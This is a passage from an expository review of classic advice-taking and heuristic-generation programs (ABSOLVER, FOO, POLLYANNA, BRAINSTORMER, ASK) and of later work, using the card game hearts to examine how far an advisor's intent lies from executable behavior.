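A better planner could have taken over some of this judgment by checking more details before showing the user a plan. It couldn't have chosen between counting clubs and remembering who failed to follow suit, because the advice gives no reason to prefer either. So BAR's user partly made up for weak search and partly supplied a preference that the advice didn't contain.

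### ABSOLVER's narrower problem

Six years after the BAR paper, Mostow and Prieditis had a program, ABSOLVER, that looked for heuristics without a person choosing each transformation. It estimated the length of a puzzle's solution by solving a simplified version of the puzzle. They wrote that it appeared to be the first mechanical generator of heuristics guaranteed to find optimal solution paths.

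The guarantee depends on *admissibility*, the property of never estimating too high. If *h*(*s*) is the estimated distance from a state *s* to the goal and *h*\*(*s*) is the true distance, then *h*(*s*) ≤ *h*\*(*s*) for every state. Prieditis (1993), in *Machine Discovery of Effective Admissible Heuristics*, gives two conditions that are enough to ensure this when a transformation *φ* turns each state of the original problem into a state of a simpler one:

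- the cost of getting from *φ*(*s*) to *φ*(*t*) is no more than the cost of getting from *s* to *t*
- if *g* is a goal in the original problem, *φ*(*g*) is a goal in the simpler one

Transforming every state along a shortest solution to the original problem gives a solution to the simpler problem, and no step becomes longer. The simpler problem's shortest solution may be shorter than the original's but can't be longer, so using its length as an estimate never overestimates the original's. This remains true after further transformations of the same kind.

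Any sequence of ABSOLVER's simplifying transformations produced an admissible heuristic, whereas FOO's approximations had no such guarantee. This was a large advantage, because a bad choice of transformations could waste time or give a useless estimate but couldn't make the heuristic inadmissible.

The Eight Puzzle shows how the transformations worked. It has eight numbered tiles and one empty square in a 3 × 3 frame, and a move slides a neighboring tile into the empty square. If we ignore the empty square, any tile can move to any neighboring position, even on top of another tile. The minimum number of moves is then the sum of the rows and columns each tile has to cross. Programmers already knew this estimate as the *Manhattan distance*, and it is admissible because each move in the real puzzle brings at most one tile one position closer.

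The tiles and the empty square can be arranged in 9! = 362,880 ways, but the transformation lets tiles share a position, which raises the number to 9⁸, or about 43 million. Because the tiles no longer get in each other's way, a program can then solve eight separate problems with nine positions each, 72 positions in all. A program that selected steps by the size of their results would have rejected the step that makes this split possible, just as it would have rejected unfolding in FOO.

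The first version of ABSOLVER dealt with this by searching all the simplified problems. Prieditis says that for most problems there were too many. In the Eight Puzzle, a program that can keep or drop each of nine parts of the goal and three preconditions for a move has 2¹² = 4,096 versions to search. Ten more such choices would raise the number to over four million.

ABSOLVER II, his later version, used means-ends analysis to look for simplifications that would let it solve the problem faster. In the Eight Puzzle, one such simplification is to treat the tiles separately. The empty square prevents this, because moving tile 1 changes where the empty square is, and moving tile 2 requires it to be somewhere else. The program identified this interaction and dropped the empty square from the rules for moving. It also dropped the empty square from the goal, because otherwise it might have had to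 disturb a finished tile to put the empty square in the right place.

ABSOLVER II used a difference table with seven kinds of simplification and four ways of speeding up a problem to choose among transformations. Prieditis filled it in from experience applying the method by hand. A decade after BAR had avoided hand-coded tables, a program from the same line of research was using one. This was reasonable because 28 entries are not hard to maintain, but someone who added a new simplification would have had to work out where it belonged.

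The Fool's Disk puzzle shows how ABSOLVER II handled steps that had no immediate benefit. Four concentric disks carry eight numbers each, and the player turns them until the numbers along each of the eight radii add up to 12. There are 32 possible moves, one for each disk in each position. The program looked for pairs of radii to add together, because this might make some moves identical and allow it to remove the duplicates.

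The program still had 32 moves after adding one pair of opposite radii, and again after adding a second. The number dropped to 16 only after the program had combined all four opposite pairs, because giving a disk a half-turn then no longer made any difference. It kept going through the unproductive steps because it had a separate measure of progress. For each pair of radii, it counted how many pairs of moves had the same total there, and it chose the pair of radii with the highest count. Opposite radii had the highest counts long before the number of moves fell.

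With the resulting heuristic, a search examined about 45 times fewer states than an exhaustive one. ABSOLVER II had considered only 2.7% of the 256 simplifications available, or about seven. (For the Manhattan distance, Prieditis gives 0.0024% of 4,096, which would be a tenth of one simplification, so that figure is probably a slip.)

In six of thirteen domains, ABSOLVER II found heuristics that Prieditis considered effective. The best, for Rubik's Cube, was the minimum number of moves needed to place the centers plus the minimum needed to place the corners. Using it made finding long solutions roughly a hundred million times faster than the expected time for exhaustive search, and Prieditis describes it as the first known nontrivial admissible heuristic for the cube. He defines "effective" as a speedup of roughly ten times or more, yet he counts a heuristic for the colored-cube puzzle Instant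 Insanity that reduced the number of states by a factor of only 2.61.

In other domains, the program found admissible but weak heuristics. For the traveling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, Prieditis could derive a well-known and more accurate heuristic by hand, but ABSOLVER II couldn't because it lacked one of the necessary speedups. Neither Prieditis nor the program found an effective heuristic for eight queens, where the task is to place eight chess queens so that none attacks another, because every simplification that made the problem fast to solve also removed too much of its difficulty.

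Narrowing the problem therefore removed much of the work that FOO and BAR left to people. ABSOLVER II didn't need anyone to judge whether an approximation was safe, and it stopped at the first simplified problem it could speed up. People still wrote the problem in a suitable form, filled in the difference table and decided when to compute a table of distances in advance. The Rubik's Cube result depended on a precomputed distance table. People also had to test whether a heuristic was any good, because an admissible heuristic, such as one that estimates zero for every state, can still be inaccurate.

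Search control remained difficult even with this help. ABSOLVER II sometimes dropped more than necessary to make a problem separable. Prieditis suggested instead having the program treat a problem as separable until experience showed otherwise. The estimates could then be too high, so the program would lose its guarantee, but he thought this might sometimes be the only way to limit the effort of finding and computing a heuristic.

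## Did the derived procedures play hearts well?

For almost two decades, nobody seems to have tested how well the derived procedures played hearts. Fürnkranz and colleagues did so in 2000, but first they needed a way to combine FOO's eleven procedures, because a player can play only one card per turn.

### From eleven procedures to one card

Six of the eleven procedures suggest cards to play. Two of these, the search and the comparison with the highest card on the table, are versions of "avoid taking points". Two more are the plain and cautious ways of flushing the queen. The last two are for getting the lead by taking the trick and for getting void in a suit. The other five procedures describe the position. One checks whether an opponent still holds the queen of spades, and the rest are the void tests and card counts described earlier.

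The suggestions often conflict. In the earlier position, the last player holds the 4, 10 and king of hearts, with the jack and 6 on the table. Both versions of "avoid taking points" suggest the 4 and the 10, while "get the lead" suggests the king. The advice doesn't specify which aim matters more in this trick. Even if avoiding points takes priority, the program still has to choose between the 4 and the 10.

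Mostow's advice to "get void" can leave the choice of card completely open. It doesn't specify a suit, so Fürnkranz and colleagues split it into four pieces, one for each suit. When the player leads or can't follow suit, each piece suggests every card of its suit, so together they suggest the whole hand.

A programmer could settle such conflicts by hand, for example by always putting "avoid taking points" first. But that would add the programmer's own knowledge of hearts, so a good result would be weaker evidence about the advice Mostow had derived.

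### Counting votes

The simplest player that Fürnkranz and colleagues built gives each card one vote for every piece of advice that suggests it. It plays the card with the most votes and breaks ties at random. In the position above, the 4 and the 10 get two votes each and the king gets one, so the program plays the 4 or the 10 with equal probability.

This player uses only part of Mostow's work. The procedures that describe the position don't vote, because knowing, for example, that an opponent is void in clubs doesn't by itself suggest a card. The four "get void" pieces do vote, but whenever they apply, together they give each legal card exactly one vote, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

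The votes also depend on how many procedures Mostow happened to derive for each aim. While the queen is still out of sight, leading the five of spades gets two votes for flushing her, because it follows from both versions of that advice. Flushing the queen therefore has twice as much influence as getting the lead, though nobody decided it should.

### Learning how much each piece of advice is worth

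To replace these accidental weights, Fürnkranz and colleagues used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program adjusts its behavior according to its results. Their programs give each piece of advice about choosing a card a *weight*, a number that can change with the position. For each card, the program adds up the weights of all the advice that suggests it, and it plays the card with the highest total.

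The procedures that describe the position now determine which weights apply. For example, a learner could give "get the lead" a low weight when an opponent is void in a suit and might throw the queen, and a higher weight once the queen has been played.

One learner stored its weights in a table. It described each position with nine yes-or-no facts, one about the queen and eight about whether each of the two opponents was void in each of the four suits. That gave 2⁹ = 512 possible descriptions. There were nine pieces of card-choosing advice, counting "get void" as four, so the table held 512 × 9 = 4,608 weights.

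The table left out the card counts. Each of the four counts can be anything from 0 to 13, so including them would have multiplied the number of descriptions by 14⁴, or 38,416. A second learner used a small neural network instead of a table. The network could take the counts as inputs because it didn't need a separate entry for every combination. It had 17 inputs, 13 hidden units and 9 outputs, one for the weight of each piece of card-choosing advice.

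Both learners had to work out which advice deserved credit for a score that they saw only at the end of the game. In the table learner, the update after each trick was:

*w* ← *w* + *α*(*w*′ − *w*)

Here *w* is the weight of a piece of advice that suggested the card just played, *w*′ is the weight of the same advice in the next position, and *α* is a small step size. For example, if *w* is 0.5, *w*′ is 0.7 and *α* is 0.1, the new weight is 0.52. After the last trick, the program replaces *w*′ with the result of the game, scaled from 0 for the worst possible score to 1 for the best. Over many games, the results influence the weights for earlier tricks. Advice that didn't suggest the card keeps its old weight.

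Each weight is therefore an estimate of how well the game will go if the player follows that advice. Fürnkranz and colleagues found that adding the weights worked better than following the piece of advice with the highest estimate. They thought that combining several uncertain estimates was safer than trusting one. A drawback of adding is that a card backed by three pieces of advice at 0.4 each beats a card backed by one at 0.9, even though the learner estimated each weight separately and never learned what their sum should mean.

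### Three tournaments of 100,000 games

For the main test, Fürnkranz and colleagues trained three network learners by having them play each other, starting from different random weights. They then stopped the learning and entered each learner in a tournament against the voting player and a player that chose legal cards at random. The opponents swapped seats halfway through because, in an earlier test against two identical voting players, the one who played right after the learner did substantially worse than the one who played right before it.

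The table gives average points per game, so lower scores are better. The last two columns are differences between those averages.

| Tournament | Learner | Voting player | Random player | Voting player's lead over random | Learner's lead over voting player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.86 | 4.17 | 6.90 | 2.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 3.45 | 4.36 | 7.22 | 2.86 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 3.59 | 4.26 | 6.97 | 2.71 | 0.67 |

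The voting player took about 40% fewer points than the random player, and the learners took between 7% and 21% fewer than the voting player. On average, the unweighted advice reduced the points taken by 2.77 a game and the learned weights reduced them by another 0.63, so the advice alone accounted for about four fifths of the gap between random play and the learners. Mostow's procedures were clearly useful, even in a player that combined them crudely.

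These leads make the improvement look larger than it was, because a penalty card that one player avoids goes to another. The three players shared about 15 points a game, so equally good players would have averaged about 5 each. Compared with that, the voting player did about 0.7 points better, the learners about 1.3 points better, and the random player 2 points worse.

Luck with the cards can't explain the differences in average score. Even if a player's score typically varied by 8 points from game to game, the average over 100,000 games would have a standard error of only about 0.025. Differences between training runs had a larger effect. The best and worst learners were trained by the same method but differed by 0.41 points, more than the worst learner's lead over the voting player. Three training runs are enough to show that learning helped, but not to estimate precisely how much.

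The table learner learned faster than the network but ended up slightly worse. It started with equal weights, so at first it played exactly like the voting player. After 1,000 training games against random opponents it played worse than that, but it then improved and reached its best level after about 10,000. In some runs the network got a little worse after its peak, and Fürnkranz and colleagues couldn't explain why.

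### Why the learners stopped improving

These results don't show that the learners played hearts well. One of their tournament opponents chose cards without regard to the game, and the other used the same advice without weights. Fürnkranz and colleagues were not trying to build a strong player and report no games against people or other hearts programs. The learners also had no advice about the jack of diamonds or shooting the moon, both of which counted in the scoring.

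The learners peaked at almost the same level in several training arrangements. Fürnkranz and colleagues took this as evidence that the advice itself limited how much the learners could improve.

Their design supports this explanation. The weights belong to pieces of advice, so if exactly the same pieces suggest two cards, those cards always tie. In the position with the jack and 6 of hearts on the table, the same two pieces suggest both the 4 and the 10. The 10 is usually the better card to get rid of, but a learner will choose between them at random no matter how long it trains.

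Another tie is worse for the learner. Only "get the lead" applies in the earlier position where the last player has to win the trick with either the king or the queen of spades, and it suggests both cards. The learner takes one point half the time and fourteen the other half, an average of 7.5.

But the learners also shared a simple training method whose settings nobody had tuned, and that could have kept them all at a similar level. Giving the same learners more advice, or giving the same advice to a better learner, would help separate the two causes. A program could also improve the advice as it played. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention a system by Gordon and Subramanian that did this in another setting, changing the rules themselves as well as their strengths. In hearts, such a system might learn to prefer the highest card that would still lose the trick.

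The tournaments also tested all the advice at once. No games left out a single piece of advice, so it is impossible to tell whether most of the benefit came from "avoid taking points" or whether "get the lead" helped at all.

### How POLLYANNA generated its candidates

Ellman's POLLYANNA tested alternative ways of playing hearts separately. It started from the rules and the aim of finishing with few points, without any advice. Its starting theory would choose a card by averaging the final score over all the ways the hidden cards might lie and the game might continue, which was exact but impossibly slow. Simplifying assumptions were then applied to this theory, such as replacing a quantity with a constant or treating all its possible values as equally likely. As with FOO, a person chose each step and the program carried it out.

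Ellman (1989), in *Integrated Analytic and Empirical Learning of Approximations for Intractable Theories*, describes the formula that resulted. It ignores differences in everything beyond the next trick and estimates the score for playing a card as:

score = *pv* + *p*′*v*′ + constant

*p* is the chance that the card wins the current trick, and *v* is the number of points expected in that trick. The other two quantities, *p*′ and *v*′, are the same estimates for the next trick, once the card has left the player's hand. POLLYANNA could calculate each of the four from the position or replace it with a constant. This gave 2⁴ = 16 versions, and different ways of calculating the quantities raised the total to 72.

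Even the calculated quantities were rough. To estimate *p*, POLLYANNA assumed that each opponent who had yet to play was equally likely to play any card in the deck, so it counted the 39 cards of other suits as possible plays even for opponents who had to follow suit. If a player leads the 4 of hearts in the four-player game, those 39 cards and the 2 and 3 of hearts can't beat it. The estimated chance of winning is therefore (41/52)³, or 49%, which is far too high early in a deal. For the king it is (50/52)³, or 89%. But a player who wants the card least likely to win needs only the correct ranking, and the formula does rank the 4 below the king.

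### Testing the candidates against a teacher

POLLYANNA compared each version's choices with those of a "teacher", another program based on the strategy of an experienced student player. The teacher first looked for cards sure to take no points in the current trick. If it found any, it chose among them by getting rid of cards likely to cause trouble later.

If *T* is the set of cards that a version rates as best and *G* is the set that the teacher considers good, the version's accuracy in that position is:

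accuracy = |*T* ∩ *G*| / |*T*|

This is the chance that the teacher would accept a card picked at random from *T*. For example, suppose the jack, 6 and 3 of hearts are on the table in the four-player game, and the last player holds the 4, 10 and king. A teacher that gets rid of high cards accepts only the 10. The accuracies below are worked out for this position alone and are not Ellman's test results.

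| What the version calculates | Resulting heuristic | Cards rated best | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Play any card | 4, 10 and king | 1/3 |
| Chance of winning the next trick | Play the highest card | King | 0 |
| Chance of winning the current trick | Lose this trick if possible | 4 and 10 | 1/2 |
| Chance of winning either trick | Play the highest card that loses | 10 | 1 |

"Play the highest card" comes from the same formula and kinds of assumption as the others, but Ellman considers it worse than playing at random. It is meant to avoid winning later tricks, but it ignores that a high card may win this one. Another version uses the chance of winning the current trick and the points expected in the next. If every card it can play will win, it plays the one with the most points. With the king and queen of spades, it would play the queen, as FOO's low-card rule does.

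In *Mechanical Generation of Heuristics for Intractable Theories*, Ellman (1988) gives this mixture of good and bad results as the reason to add testing. The form of an assumption doesn't show how much it will harm play. The assumption that opponents might play any card is false in almost every trick, yet it can lead to a sensible heuristic. Ignoring the current trick produces a terrible heuristic, though it may look like just another simplification.

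POLLYANNA also counted the basic operations each version used, such as function calls, arithmetic and comparisons. Its user could ask for the version that met a given standard of accuracy with the fewest operations. The program started with the simplest version and moved to ones that needed more computation only when the simpler ones made too many mistakes on the examples.

Ellman's *Approximate Theory Formation* (1988) presented the first tests, which used candidates he had written by hand. Their accuracy and speed varied widely. Among the candidates POLLYANNA generated, Ellman found a gradual tradeoff, from quick versions that often chose wrongly to slower ones that made fewer mistakes. He judged that the better heuristics played at the level of a human novice. The program could also represent expert play, but only in forms that took far too long to run.

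Accuracy in these tests means agreement with the teacher, which isn't quite the same as playing well. "Play the highest card that loses" resembles the teacher's own method, so it was likely to score well whether or not that method was good. The measure also treats all mistakes alike, so wasting the 4 of hearts counts as much as taking the queen of spades. Ellman suggested scoring each version by its points in complete games, which would give serious mistakes more weight but require separate games for every candidate. Fürnkranz and colleagues did measure points, though for players that used all the advice together.

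POLLYANNA also had trouble combining aims. One version, which considers only the current trick, ranks the two of hearts above the ten of diamonds as a lead, but below the nine of diamonds. Where the preference switches depends on constants left over from the simplifications. Ellman thought such constants often looked arbitrary and proposed that a program learn the weights instead. Eleven years later, Fürnkranz and colleagues did this for Mostow's advice.

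## How far was the advisor's intent from executable behavior?

There were four gaps between a person saying "avoid taking points" and a program playing the way that person would want. One was that nothing connected FOO's procedures to the choice of which card to play until Fürnkranz and colleagues trained their learners.

| From | To | Who or what covered it |
|---|---|---|
| English advice | A formal expression | A person |
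| The formal expression | An executable procedure | FOO's rules, with a person choosing the steps |
| Several procedures | One card to play | Nothing in FOO; later, votes and learned weights |
| The card played | What the advisor wanted | Nobody |

The first three rows match the first three stages of the scheme Mostow and Hayes-Roth proposed in 1979. But its last stage was to apply the advice, not to check the result with the advisor.

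RAND's *Advice-Taking and Knowledge Refinement* includes a plan for repairing a program that plays badly. The repairs depend on recognizing bad play. Accidentally taking the queen of spades is easy to recognize as a mistake, but a missed opportunity is harder to spot because, under "avoid taking points," a trick without points is a success even if winning it would have been much better.

The gaps also affect each other. A person closed the first one by typing a single short line, but that line limited the advice to one trick, and every later step kept the limit. The learners of 2000 could change the weight of the resulting procedures, but they couldn't make a procedure take the next trick into account.

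Fürnkranz and colleagues describe FOO's advice about choosing cards as a "plausible move generator", which is a fair description of how far it got.

### A correct derivation of the wrong goal

Shooting the moon shows most clearly how a program can follow advice correctly and still not do what the advisor wants. In the earlier example, a player with 20 penalty points and three tricks left can shoot the moon only by playing the king of hearts, which the advice rules out.

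No step in the derivation caused this problem, because the original advice already forbids playing the king. But anyone who gives this advice to a beginner presumably wants the beginner to finish with a low score, and a program that plays the 4 or the 10 gives up a perfect score.

The advice works as a substitute for "finish with a low score" only if taking more points always makes the score worse, which stops being true at the 26th point. That doesn't matter for most players in most deals, so the advice is still good and people don't bother to mention the exception.

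The obvious repair, "avoid taking points unless you can take them all," requires someone to decide what "can" means. If it means that taking them all is still possible, the exception covers every player at the start of a deal, since nobody has taken any points yet. The advice would have no effect until an opponent took a point card. If "can" means that success is certain, the exception usually applies too late. It would help the player in the example, but a player who had successfully avoided points up to then wouldn't have 20.

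A useful exception lies somewhere between the two and depends on the odds. Suppose a player expects to take 8 points by playing safely, or 20 by trying to shoot the moon and failing. If *p* is the chance of success, trying is better on average when 20(1 − *p*) < 8, so *p* has to be above 60%. To estimate *p*, the player has to judge the strength of their hand and how soon the opponents will notice and keep back a high heart. An experienced player has a feel for this, but no derivation could recover it from the words "avoid taking points", which contain none of it.

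More computing wouldn't help either. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich credits a program with whatever knowledge it would act on if it had unlimited time and memory. He quotes an example from Allen Newell, who introduced this way of describing programs. A chess program without knowledge of repeated positions can't avoid a tie, no matter how long it runs. Similarly, a program whose goal is to avoid points in the current trick will always reject the king. If its goal were a low final score, and it had the full scoring rules, it could find the king by looking three tricks ahead.

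Dietterich also describes LEAP, a program that learned rules for designing computer chips from examples of design steps. LEAP could prove that the steps were legal, meaning that they produced a correct circuit. But it then preferred these steps to other legal ones because it assumed its examples were also good designs, which the proof didn't support. In hearts, a program can likewise prove that both the 4 and the 10 satisfy the advice, but it would have to assume that the advisor would be happy with either.

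### Is better control enough?

Mostow's own work supports the optimistic view that turning advice into procedures is a general skill a machine can have, and that FOO lacked control, meaning a good way to choose the next step. FOO's rules could already turn one piece of advice into a low-card rule or a search, and they contained nothing specific to hearts. Choosing steps is a search problem, and researchers knew how to improve search. BAR reduced the alternatives by a factor of a thousand, and ABSOLVER later found heuristics without a person picking each transformation.

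Dietterich cites FOO as a source of techniques for what he calls *symbol-level learning*, in which a program becomes more efficient but would behave exactly as before if it had unlimited time. If all of FOO's work were like this, turning advice into a procedure would take only computing effort, and a planner with good enough control could do it without help.

FOO's exact steps fit that description, but its approximations change how the player behaves. When FOO replaces "somebody must beat my card" with "my card is low", a player moving last with the 4, 10 and king loses the option of playing the 10, and extra time won't restore it. Because some cards are hidden, FOO often has to approximate in this way. The planner then has to choose a change in behavior that the advisor would accept, and a faster search doesn't determine which one that is.

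A machine that handled only the middle of the process would still be valuable. Programmers who did that work by hand also had to guess what the expert wanted, usually without a written derivation showing where they had guessed.

### Advice as an answer to a question

Jones thinks that FOO left out something more basic than control, namely the situation in which advice is given. People giving advice leave out whatever they expect the other person to work out from the problem at hand. Because FOO built its problem solver from scratch, it had no questions for the advice to answer and no situation from which to infer the unstated parts.

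This criticism fits the moon example well. An advisor watching the game who could see that the player had 20 points and an unbeatable hand would say "take this one," not "avoid taking points." That advice causes trouble because it was given before the game and the program applies it to every hand.

Jones's alternative, BRAINSTORMER, is a program that plans responses to terrorist attacks and receives advice in the form of proverbs. It first works on a problem alone until it gets stuck, storing a question whenever it can't find a piece of knowledge it is looking for. A second part of the program, the adapter, then tries to turn the proverb into an answer to one of the stored questions.

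In one example, the problem is to prevent a repeat of a hostage-taking by members of the Palestine Liberation Organization. BRAINSTORMER has a rule for preventing events by removing their causes, but it can't find a cause, so it stores questions about what explains the hostage-taking, the killing of one hostage, and the crisis as a whole. The user then offers the proverb "he who has suffered more than is fitting will do more than is lawful."

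The adapter treats this as an explanation of an illegal act. Such an explanation would answer any of the three questions, and the adapter picks the one about the whole crisis because the other two events were part of it. It still needs support for the claims that the attackers were suffering and that they attacked because of it. It finds a stock explanation for the suffering in memory, which is poor living conditions in refugee camps. It has no evidence that the suffering led to the attack, so it assumes that this is what the user meant. The planner then resumes where it got stuck and suggests building public housing for the refugees.

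Another proverb, "an old poacher makes the best keeper", requires a bigger guess. The adapter interprets it as a way to improve a defense plan, but the planner hasn't considered any defense plans, so no stored question matches. The adapter infers that the user is trying to help and so must think a defense plan would be useful. It then adopts a defense plan and suggests hiring a former terrorist to defend against terrorism.

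FOO had nothing like this. Jones points out that to make such a guess, an advice-taker needs information about how its own problem solver works, for example that the planner looks for a plan before it tries to improve one.

BRAINSTORMER still faces the problem Mostow worked on. Its adapter needs rules to translate a proverb into terms the planner can use, and Jones says this part resembles earlier advice-takers. The adapter also makes inferences beyond this translation, and they can be wrong. A user who quoted the proverb about suffering, for example, might have meant something quite different from housing. Jones presents worked examples but doesn't test how often the adapter's guesses matched what users meant.

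People often teach beginners hearts by giving them advice before a game, and a player can't ask for new advice before every card. FOO was built for this kind of advice, which has to work in hands that the advisor hasn't seen, so the context that Jones wants to use is often missing.

### Asking for advice the program can already use

Another response is to avoid the translation problem by getting people to state their knowledge in terms a program can already execute. *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Strategic Knowledge* (Gruber, 1989) reviews several tools that do this and presents Gruber's own, ASK.

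He had seen the same difficulty in medicine. He and his colleagues asked a physician how to choose tests for patients with chest pain, and the physician gave advice like "do the cheap, quick tests first" and "protect the patient against a dangerous disease." A program can't act on this advice until someone specifies which tests serve which goal, when to suspect a dangerous disease, and what to do when the goals conflict. But the physician could easily say which test he would choose for a particular patient, and why.

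ASK therefore starts from a particular choice. The program recommends actions, and a user who disagrees picks one it should have recommended and one it shouldn't have. The user then selects the features of the situation that justify the choice. The program can already compute these features, so ASK can turn them directly into a rule. It generalizes the rule to similar situations, paraphrases it for the user, shows what the rule would change and asks for approval.

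In hearts, a tool like this could handle a case that neither FOO's low-card rule nor the learners could. Suppose the program recommends the 4 and the 10 equally, as the voting player did. The user picks the 10 and explains that it is the highest card that still loses the trick. Nobody has to derive anything from "avoid taking points". The dialog also takes place during a problem, so it has some of the context that Jones found lacking in FOO.

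But the user can give that reason only if the program has a feature for "highest card that still loses". Gruber says that asking for knowledge in executable form avoids the problem of operationalizing it, but assumes that the language contains everything the expert needs to express. When it doesn't, someone has to define a new feature, which he acknowledges is itself a problem of operationalization. ASK could help with features that resembled existing ones, but the physician needed a programmer for others.

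Executable terms can also mean something different from what the expert thinks they mean. One physician using ASK wanted the program to ask all the relevant questions of one type before any of a second type. ASK used his answers to build a rule that prohibited the second type altogether. He evidently didn't notice this when he approved the rule, and the error showed up only after the program had used up the permitted questions and had nothing left to recommend.

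Something similar could easily happen in hearts. "Lead clubs before hearts" might become "never lead hearts", which would work until the player had only hearts left. FOO's translator could have misunderstood the advice in the same way. ASK let the expert work without a translator, but the expert then had to understand the difference between a rule that states a preference and one that forbids something.

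Shooting the moon would be difficult for ASK too. Gruber designed ASK for tasks in which a program can choose one action at a time using features of the current situation. He considers chess a doubtful case because a strategy often takes several moves, and a move that looks good now may turn out badly. A player trying to shoot the moon has the same problem, because playing a good card on this trick may leave them unable to win a later one. If a user could define a feature that predicted whether the attempt would succeed, ASK could learn a rule that used it, but finding that feature would take most of the effort.

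Experts may also be unable to explain their choices. Gruber notes that physicians may teach one way of diagnosing patients and practice another. He answers that ASK needs the reasons a good teacher would give for an action, not an accurate account of how the expert thought of it. This seems right for simple cases like the 10 of hearts, but an expert asked why they decided to shoot the moon might honestly say only that the hand looked strong.

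### What a long derivation measures

A beginner who hears "avoid taking points" plays a low card, while FOO needs many steps to derive the same rule. But the number of steps depends heavily on the size of FOO's rules, so a long derivation doesn't necessarily mean that the advice was far from behavior.

With the single larger rule suggested earlier, the reconstructed derivation would shrink from eighteen steps to about seven. A rule that directly produced "play a low card" would reduce it to one. The advice and the resulting play would be the same in each case, so the advisor's intent would be no closer to executable behavior.

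The number of derivation steps also depends on what the player can already do. If a program has a function that determines who wins a completed trick, "don't win a trick that has points" is operational for a player who moves last, and the derivation can stop there. Without such a function, the derivation has to continue until the advice is expressed in terms of suits and ranks.

This makes the comparison with people less striking. Gruber mentions a theory from cognitive science in which experts practice a chain of reasoning until they go directly from situation to action without noticing the steps in between. A hearts player who plays low without thinking may have learned a few rules that each combine many steps. Even a beginner has usually played other card games and knows what it means to win a trick. FOO started without any of this, so neither its slowness nor a person's speed shows how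 far the advisor's intent was from executable behavior.

A derivation's length also does not show whether the result is what the advisor wanted. A program could follow the advice "always play your lowest legal card" almost immediately, but the program would still play the queen of spades when it had to win a trick with either the queen or the king. A derivation with a hundred steps would, if every step were exact, keep the meaning of the original expression.

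Derivation lengths are more informative when the derivations use the same rules and definitions. If "get void" took five steps and "avoid taking points" took eighteen, the difference would be some evidence that the second was harder for FOO. The steps themselves are more informative than their number because they include facts an advisor would never think to mention, such as when in a trick a player takes the cards.

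### Language models that write the program

Language models can now do much of the writing that FOO's users did by hand. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave a model the rules of a game in ordinary language and records of play. The model wrote Python code to determine the legal moves, the effect of each move and when the game ended. It also wrote functions to judge positions and, in games with hidden information, to estimate what the player couldn't see. A search program then used this code to choose moves.

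They tested the method on ten games, five of which had hidden information. Four of the games were invented for the study, which made it less likely that the model was remembering existing code. The method did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from 2025, in nine of the ten games.

This greatly shortens the first three steps. The model translates English into a formal description and writes the procedures, and the search selects one move. People still need to test whether the code follows the rules. Records of play help, but they may not include rare events. For example, if nobody shot the moon in the recorded games of hearts, code that scored it wrongly could still match every record.

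The model also started from rules that define winning, so the system didn't have to work out what an advisor wanted. With the correct scoring rules for hearts, a search of this kind could find that the king is the right card in the moon example. Advice to avoid taking points in each trick would instead favor the 4 or the 10.
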